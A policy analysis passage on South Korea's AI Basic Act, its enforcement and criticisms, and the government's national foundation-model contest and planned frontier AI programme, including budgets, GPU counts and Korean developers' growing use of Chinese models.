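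The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000. Jie reports that companies face fines only if they ignore an order. Shin & Kim describe a somewhat stricter system, in which the ministry can also fine a company for failing to tell users about AI or appoint a representative in Korea.

Foreign companies with no office in Korea must appoint a representative if they exceed 1 trillion won in annual revenue, 10 billion won in revenue from AI services, or an average of a million Korean users a day. This gives the ministry someone to contact at large American developers, though a $20,000 fine would be negligible for companies of their size.

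For at least the first year, the ministry will generally not investigate or fine anyone. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters, lists exceptions for serious harm, such as deaths or human-rights violations. Lawyers disagree on whether the pause also covers corrective orders. Shin & Kim say it does, while Eichen warns companies that the ministry can still issue such orders. The first year ends on 22 January 2027, and officials have said they may extend the pause.

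### Too weak or too unclear?

In *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, Kyoungsic Min calls the law largely an empty shell. Based on the draft decree of September 2025, Min cites the delayed fines, the high compute threshold and the ministry's decision not to add high-impact areas to the list. Min expects meaningful oversight to come from Korea's privacy law, which has a stronger enforcement agency. Civil-society groups also object that the Act bans nothing. Oh Byung-il of the Digital Justice Network, quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, contrasts it with the EU's law, which prohibits some uses, such as emotion recognition in workplaces and schools.

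Companies have different complaints about the AI Basic Act. *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (Lee, 2026), published by the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, reports that 98% of 101 Korean AI startups surveyed in December 2025 said they were not ready to comply. Small firms have the same paperwork as large ones but often no legal department. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from ITIF, another Washington think tank, calls the labelling rules and compute thresholds blunt and says the law judges companies by their procedures instead of by how well their systems perform.

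Both complaints can be right, because a careful startup may spend a lot on lawyers to find out whether the law covers it, while a large company can treat the fine as a minor expense. The EU's maximum fine, €35 million, is about 2,000 times Korea's. Lee recommends a clearer definition of high-impact AI and phased enforcement with higher penalties.

Ten months after the law took effect, companies still found its scope hard to interpret. At a seminar in Seoul on 16 November 2026, Kang Ji-won of the law firm Bae, Kim & Lee gave the example of a bank that screens loan applicants with AI it built itself. Because the Act covers companies that "provide" AI, the bank could argue that it only uses the AI internally and need not tell applicants about it. Applicants who do not know that AI scored them can hardly challenge the result. Kang presented this as a possible reading that the law should rule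 out, according to *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (김, 2026). At the same event, Jeong Jun-hwa, a parliamentary researcher, said the Act did too little to compensate victims or to divide responsibility when an AI agent causes harm.

Deputy minister Kim Kyeong-man conceded in January that the law was imperfect but defended it as a beginning: "It passed because we needed a foundation to keep the discussion going." The ministry set up a help desk and later opened an early review with companies, academics and civil society. This is a reasonable answer to the startups, who mostly need clear guidance and time, but a weaker one to critics like Min, because a longer discussion also postpones the first real test of the rules.

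### The 2026 changes

The National Assembly amended the Act on 30 December 2025, before it took effect. The parts of the amendment that needed detailed rules came into force on 21 July 2026. They give AI products priority in public procurement and support people who have difficulty using AI. The government's draft decree extended that group to include jobseekers, farmers and women returning to work, according to Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026). In the Ministry of Science and ICT's contents list of the amended Act (2026), all three new articles are in the chapter on developing the industry rather than the one on safety and trust.

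On 6 November 2026 the National AI Strategy Committee, which coordinates AI policy under the president, adopted a framework for future legislation. *기본법 우선 등 'AI 입법 프레임워크' 나왔다…AI전략위, 7개 TF 신설* (박, 2026) reports that members of parliament had proposed 477 bills mentioning AI in about 29 months, compared with 170 in the previous parliament's four years. The committee wants ministries to amend the Basic Act or other existing laws before writing new ones, and to clarify companies' present duties before adding more. Defence and national security are exceptions because the Basic Act does not cover them.

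The framework's four principles do not mention superintelligence, according to 김 (2026), *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*. In a separate decision at the same meeting, the committee created a task force that has until June 2027 to find ten ways to strengthen the national AI plan for an age of superintelligence. This decision commits the government to planning but puts no new duties on developers.

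The framework does call for fast legislation when AI misuse endangers people's lives or rights and existing law is inadequate, but only once that danger has become real. Waiting may be sensible for fraud or deepfakes, where lawmakers can learn from early cases. It is much less suitable for superintelligence, because the first serious accident could be very large.

### Can Korea bring the great powers together?

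In *Major Commitments Launched at the AI Seoul Summit*, Tom Ramage calls Korea "an important facilitator" of international talks on AI. Ramage works for the Korea Economic Institute of America, a registered agent of a Korean state research body, so some enthusiasm is to be expected. But there is evidence for the claim. Korea hosted a summit on military AI in September 2024, a few months after the Seoul Summit. In November 2025 it chaired the Asia-Pacific summit in Gyeongju, where leaders of the member economies, including the United States and China, adopted a non-binding AI initiative.

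Korea's government wants to do more of this work. Its plan to become one of the world's top three AI powers includes contributing to a "global AI basic society", and in October 2026 the finance minister promised help so that no country is left behind, according to The Korea Herald's *Finance minister pledges support for global 'AI basic society'* (2026). The strategy committee has also set up a task force on global AI cooperation. These efforts mostly concern access to AI, and governments can agree on access more easily than on limits to the most powerful models.

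The Seoul Summit is weak evidence that Korea can mediate between the United States and China. The organisers invited China only to the ministers' day, and China did not sign the ministers' statement. However, the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai was one of the first signatories of the company commitments. Korea's alliance with the United States also makes it an unlikely neutral party in a dispute over AI.

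Some analysts doubt that any middle power can do much to shape AI safety rules. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) summarises Anton Leicht's argument that international agreements cannot bind a US government that sees control over its own AI development as a strategic necessity. Leicht advises middle powers to regulate how people use AI instead of how companies build it. A national law like Korea's may also produce more paperwork without changing the models themselves, because a developer can sell the same model everywhere and write extra documents for the countries that require them.

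Schwab and colleagues are more hopeful. They accept that a middle power acting alone cannot write treaties that constrain the leading laboratories, but they think it can help build the practical systems that support such agreements, such as common tests and channels for reporting incidents. The network of safety institutes that began in Seoul is one such system. Korea's institute can help design the tests, but it needs access from American and Chinese developers to run them on the most capable models before release, and Korean law does not oblige those developers to give it.

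## Korea's attempt to become a top-three AI power

Korea would rely less on American and Chinese developers if its own companies could build leading models. Since 2025 the government has pursued its goal of third place in AI through a contest in which Korean companies train general-purpose models with state support. It plans to spend far more in 2027 on a second programme with a higher target.

### What "top three" means

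Korea has kept this goal through a change of president. In September 2024, Yoon launched a national AI committee and set a target of third place by 2027. Lee campaigned on the same goal in 2025 and promised 100 trillion won (about $75 billion) of public and private investment.

There is no agreed ranking of AI powers that shows which country is third. Officials tend to cite tests of Korean models, while some outside rankings measure much more than models. Boston Consulting Group uses 33 indicators, including measures of regulation and an economy's readiness to adopt AI. In October 2026 it put Korea in its leading group for the first time, according to 김 (2026), in *[AI는 지금] AI 3강에 9.4조 쏟는 한국…경쟁국 전략은*. But that group has seven members, including Britain, Canada, Singapore and Japan.

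Stanford University's AI Index counts the "notable" models that each country releases. Two sources attribute different figures for 2025 to its 2026 edition. EconoTimes' *South Korea Targets Top-Three AI Status as Model Output Trails Rivals* gives Korea five models, while 吳 (2026), in *美中稱霸全球AI市場 韓國K-AI四大企業競逐核心模型*, gives it eight and adds figures for private investment.

| 2025 | South Korea | China | United States |
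|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models, lower count | 5 | 30 | 50 |
| Notable models, higher count | 8 | 35 | 59 |
| Private AI investment | about $1 billion | $12.4 billion | $285.9 billion |

The higher count raises the totals for all three countries, so the difference more likely reflects an update to the data than a dispute about particular Korean models. Stanford takes its list from Epoch AI, which keeps adding models after their release. On either count, Korea is much closer to the countries below it than to China. The investment figures leave out government money, which matters a lot in China, but the gap with the United States is too large for that to change the conclusion.

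### The contest to build a national model

The national foundation model project began in June 2025. Its original target was about 95% of the performance of the world's leading models. The government lends GPUs to the competing teams, gives them access to data, and drops the weakest after each round.

The project's rules require teams to train their models from scratch, starting with random weights and doing all the training themselves. They may use published techniques, but they can't take the cheaper and very common approach of downloading a foreign model and continuing to train it on Korean text. The government wants Korean engineers to learn the whole process and a model that no foreign company can claim rights over.

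The ministry chose five teams, led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Naver Cloud, NC AI and the startup Upstage. In January 2026 it eliminated NC AI for its low score and Naver for breaking the rule that models be built from scratch. Naver's vision encoder, the part of its model that turns images into numbers the language model can process, used weights from Alibaba's Qwen. Naver said it had built the core of the model itself and chosen a proven encoder for practical reasons.

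The decision makes more sense if the aim is to learn how to build every part of a model than if it is to protect against a foreign cutoff. One borrowed encoder matters much less for protection, because Naver already had the weights and could train a replacement later. In February, the ministry filled the open place with a startup, Motif Technologies.

In August the ministry eliminated Motif, which had the best result of the four remaining teams on the main international test. Its model, Motif 3, scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. The model ranked tenth in the world and first outside the United States and China, according to *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (Lee, 2026). Ryu Je-myung, the second vice science minister, said that Motif had done worse on usability and practical applications. A month earlier, the ministry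 had promised a model ranked around the top ten in the world by the end of the year.

Benchmarks were worth 40 of the 100 points. Ten outside experts could award up to 35 more, and users up to 25. The users were 49 heads of AI startups and 185 members of the public. Their highest and lowest team scores were 5 points apart, enough to cancel Motif's lead on the index.

The ministry did not publish index scores for LG, SK Telecom and Upstage, beyond saying that all of them exceeded 31. But the points it awarded allow an estimate. The index was worth 25 points, of which Motif received 11.9, and the average for the four teams was 9.48, according to 서 (2026), in *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위*. The other three therefore averaged:

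(4 × 9.48 − 11.9) ÷ 3 ≈ 8.7 points

The ministry gave Motif points equal to about a quarter of its index score. If it converted every score the same way, the three surviving teams averaged about 35 on the index, or 74% of Motif's score. The best American and Chinese models scored higher than Motif, so in August the survivors were far below the 95% target, at least on this test. Ryu nevertheless said the gap with the world's best had narrowed since the first round and that this strengthened Korea's position as one of the top three.

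The ministry plans to choose two finalists in February 2027, and the experts quoted in *독파모 3차 평가 어떻게…전문가들 "벤치마크 다변화·사용성 구체화" 제언* (서, 2026) disagree about how it should judge them. Choi Byung-ho of Korea University thinks a sovereign model should suit Korean factories, language and security needs. Lee Seung-hyun of Gachon University would limit an index like Artificial Analysis's to 20–30% of the marks, since a higher share would direct public money towards success on a foreign leaderboard. Ahn Kwang-seob of Sejong University wants a wider range of tests, because a good model should do well on any of them. The August round gave the index 25% of the marks, which is within Lee's limit, so his proposal would not have prevented Motif's elimination. Lee also suggested assessing usability through measures such as response time and running cost, which might have made the result easier to accept.

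### Why the government added a frontier programme

In April 2026 Anthropic previewed a much more capable model, Claude Mythos. Korean officials worried about AI-powered cyberattacks and about losing access to the best tools for stopping them. Losing access soon looked more realistic when Washington briefly restricted exports of several advanced models, including Mythos 5. *Why South Korea is racing to build a sovereign AI model* (Park, 2026) reports that the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, responded in July by promising a Korean cybersecurity model by the end of the year. The ministry would make it by training existing Korean models on security data.

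The government also decided to aim for a frontier model. It will invest 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) in a programme due to start in March 2027, about nine times the 530 billion won it expected to spend on the original contest. *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) reports that 3.9 trillion won will pay for 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin GPUs and 800 billion won for training data. That is roughly $285,000 per GPU, which presumably includes servers and networking. The government will take a stake in the venture instead of giving grants, so that the public shares in any profits. Companies must also add private money.

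A rough calculation shows how much difference the extra GPUs could make. Each team in the contest has about 1,000 of Nvidia's B200 GPUs for the second half of 2026. A B200 can perform about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision often used for training, and developers typically achieve about 40% of the maximum. Half a year is about 1.6 × 10⁷ seconds, so:

1,000 × (2.25 × 10¹⁵) × 0.4 × (1.6 × 10⁷) ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations

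Ten times as many GPUs would raise this to 1.4 × 10²⁶ even if Vera Rubin were only as fast as the B200, and it is considerably faster. The frontier programme could therefore produce the first Korean model to pass the AI Basic Act's compute threshold for safety duties.

It would still be small by American standards. Amazon spent more than $120 billion on capital investment in 2025, much of it on data centres and chips, so the Korean government's contribution is about what Amazon spent in ten days. Ryu says competing with the richest American companies on equal terms is unrealistic. At a meeting with reporters in October, he set the more modest aim of coming close to China's best open models, whose weights anyone can download, according to 안 (2026), in *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진" [일문일답]*.

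The ministry first considered giving the new money to the two winners of the existing contest. Bae told the National Assembly in October that this would have raised each company's support from about 1,000 GPUs to more than 10,000 and invited accusations of favouritism. The ministry therefore opened the programme to other companies. Park Jeong-ha, an opposition lawmaker, put the full cost at 16 trillion won, including 11 trillion from private investors, and warned that the government might pressure companies to contribute and then hand one group a monopoly. He also complained that the ministry had not submitted basic planning documents. Bae replied that it had handed over every official record, according to 서 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정*.

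### Money, chips and electricity

The National Assembly passed the 2027 budget on 2 December 2026. The science ministry will receive a record 29.7 trillion won and spend 9.4 trillion of it on AI, according to 박 (2026), in *과기정통부 내년 예산 29.7조 확정...AI에 9.4조 투입*. The AI budget is 84% higher than in 2026 and includes 4.6 trillion won for the GPUs, data and staff needed to build a top-tier model, which is essentially the frontier programme. Reports give that sum as either 4.6 or 4.7 trillion because the ministry's original proposal was 4.675 trillion.

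The government will also spend 250 billion won on a free public chatbot and AI agents that run on Korean models, a smaller item that may matter more for whether anyone uses those models. 서 (2026), in *[2027 예산안] 과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*, reports that this should pay for about 2,000 rented B200 GPUs and serve up to 10 million people a day. Koh Byoung-chul, a computer scientist at Keimyung University quoted by 김, wants the government to buy commercial Korean AI services instead of developing its own chatbots, because startups need a first customer before they can win others.

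Most of Korea's new computing power will belong to companies. Of the 260,000 GPUs that Nvidia promised Korea in October 2025, the government, Samsung, SK Group and Hyundai are each due to get 50,000, and Naver 60,000. The companies want them largely for their own factories, robots and cloud services, so the pledge is a poor measure of how much computing power Korea could put into one frontier model.

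At about 2 kilowatts each, including cooling and networking, those 260,000 GPUs would draw roughly 520 megawatts of electricity, more than a third of the output of one of Korea's newest nuclear reactors. SK, GS, Naver and others plan to invest 550 trillion won in larger, gigawatt-scale data centres, according to 정 (2026), in *3대 메가 프로젝트 총력, 한국형 챗GPT 올해 나온다*. A data centre drawing one gigawatt all year would use 8.8 terawatt-hours, about 1.6% of Korea's current electricity consumption.

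Korea's main difficulty is moving the power. Demand is concentrated around Seoul, while many large power plants are on the coasts, and local opposition has delayed the transmission lines between them for years. Since 2024, new users that need 10 megawatts or more have had to pass an assessment of their effect on the grid. The government has set up a task force to help data-centre companies find sites and power and obtain permits. Building data centres near the plants avoids part of the problem. In November, President Lee attended the groundbreaking for one in Donghae, on the east coast.

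### Korean developers are choosing Chinese models

Korean developers increasingly build on Chinese models. The think tank Rockbridge Network Korea examined 1,845 models that Korean accounts published on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, between January and August 2026. Chinese models were the basis for 49.3% of them, American models for 35.9% and Korean models for 14.9%. *Nearly half of new Korean AI services based on Chinese foundation models* (Lee, 2026) reports that the Chinese share was 1.2% in 2023 and 22% in 2025.

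Alibaba's Qwen, which comes in many sizes and supports 119 languages, accounts for almost the entire Chinese share. Naver lost its place because it used an encoder from Qwen. LG's EXAONE was the most popular Korean choice, with 9.3%.

These figures count published models whether or not anyone uses them, and many are small experiments. They also exclude services that run on closed models such as ChatGPT or Claude. But they do show what developers choose when they want a model they can modify, and these limitations are unlikely to explain the rapid change since 2023.

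Cost is one reason for the change. The price of output from Chinese models was about one thirty-fourth that of comparable leading models. But running a complete set of benchmarks on the Chinese models cost about a quarter as much, probably because they needed far more text to finish the same tasks.

In a survey of 102 small and medium-sized companies, 80.2% said they worried that Chinese models might leak their data. That concern applies mainly to services hosted by Chinese companies. A company that downloads Qwen and runs it on its own servers does not have to send data to Alibaba. But the next version could be closed or have a stricter licence, or American sanctions could make it risky to keep using Chinese models.

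### Does Korea need its own frontier model?

Bae argues that without a frontier model Korea could become subordinate to other countries, The Korea Herald reports in *Science ministry to inject $3.49 bl for AI model* (2026). The brief American restrictions support his argument. A government that relies on foreign AI to defend its power stations and banks is vulnerable if the supplier's government can withdraw access. Seoul could use Korean memory chips to bargain for access, but a cyberattack might come before the two governments reach a deal.

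If the programme meets Ryu's target, Korea will have a model almost as good as ones that Chinese companies already give away. Korea would mainly be paying for a model whose training data it can inspect and for engineers who can build the next version if foreign supplies stop. Those benefits may well be worth $3.5 billion, but a secure and good enough Korean model would provide them even if it ranked well below third. The programme would end only some of Korea's dependence on the United States, because it will train its model on 10,000 American GPUs.

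Others would have Korea put industry and robots first. Korea has 1,220 industrial robots for every 10,000 manufacturing workers, the highest density in the world. By 2030, the government wants 20 trillion won of public and private investment in manufacturing AI and aims to lead the world in physical AI, meaning AI that controls robots and other machines. Korean manufacturers have an advantage in their years of production-line data, which American AI companies cannot collect from the internet, though perhaps few of Korea's industrial robots use AI at present. Specialising would not remove the dependence on foreign models, because developers often build industrial systems on general-purpose models.

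The government is paying for both, and some experts see duplication. Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University expects companies and public bodies to prefer the frontier model once it exists, which would leave little reason to continue the original contest. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University warns against buying the same datasets twice. He also wants the ministry to specify what the new programme should achieve, since the leading models will have advanced by next year. Both spoke to Lee (2026) for *[COVER STORY] Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*.

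Bae answers that the two programmes meet different needs. The original contest will supply models for industry and public services, while the frontier programme will deal with cyber threats and scientific problems that current models cannot solve. The two finalists can join the frontier programme or concentrate on industrial uses.

The division is sensible in principle, because a factory may prefer a small, cheap model to the most capable one available. But the contest was meant to produce a model close to the frontier, and the ministry gave it an industrial role only after that target had moved out of reach. The finalists also have a strong reason to join the better-funded programme. If both do, few of Korea's best model developers will be left to build the industrial models that Bae has promised.
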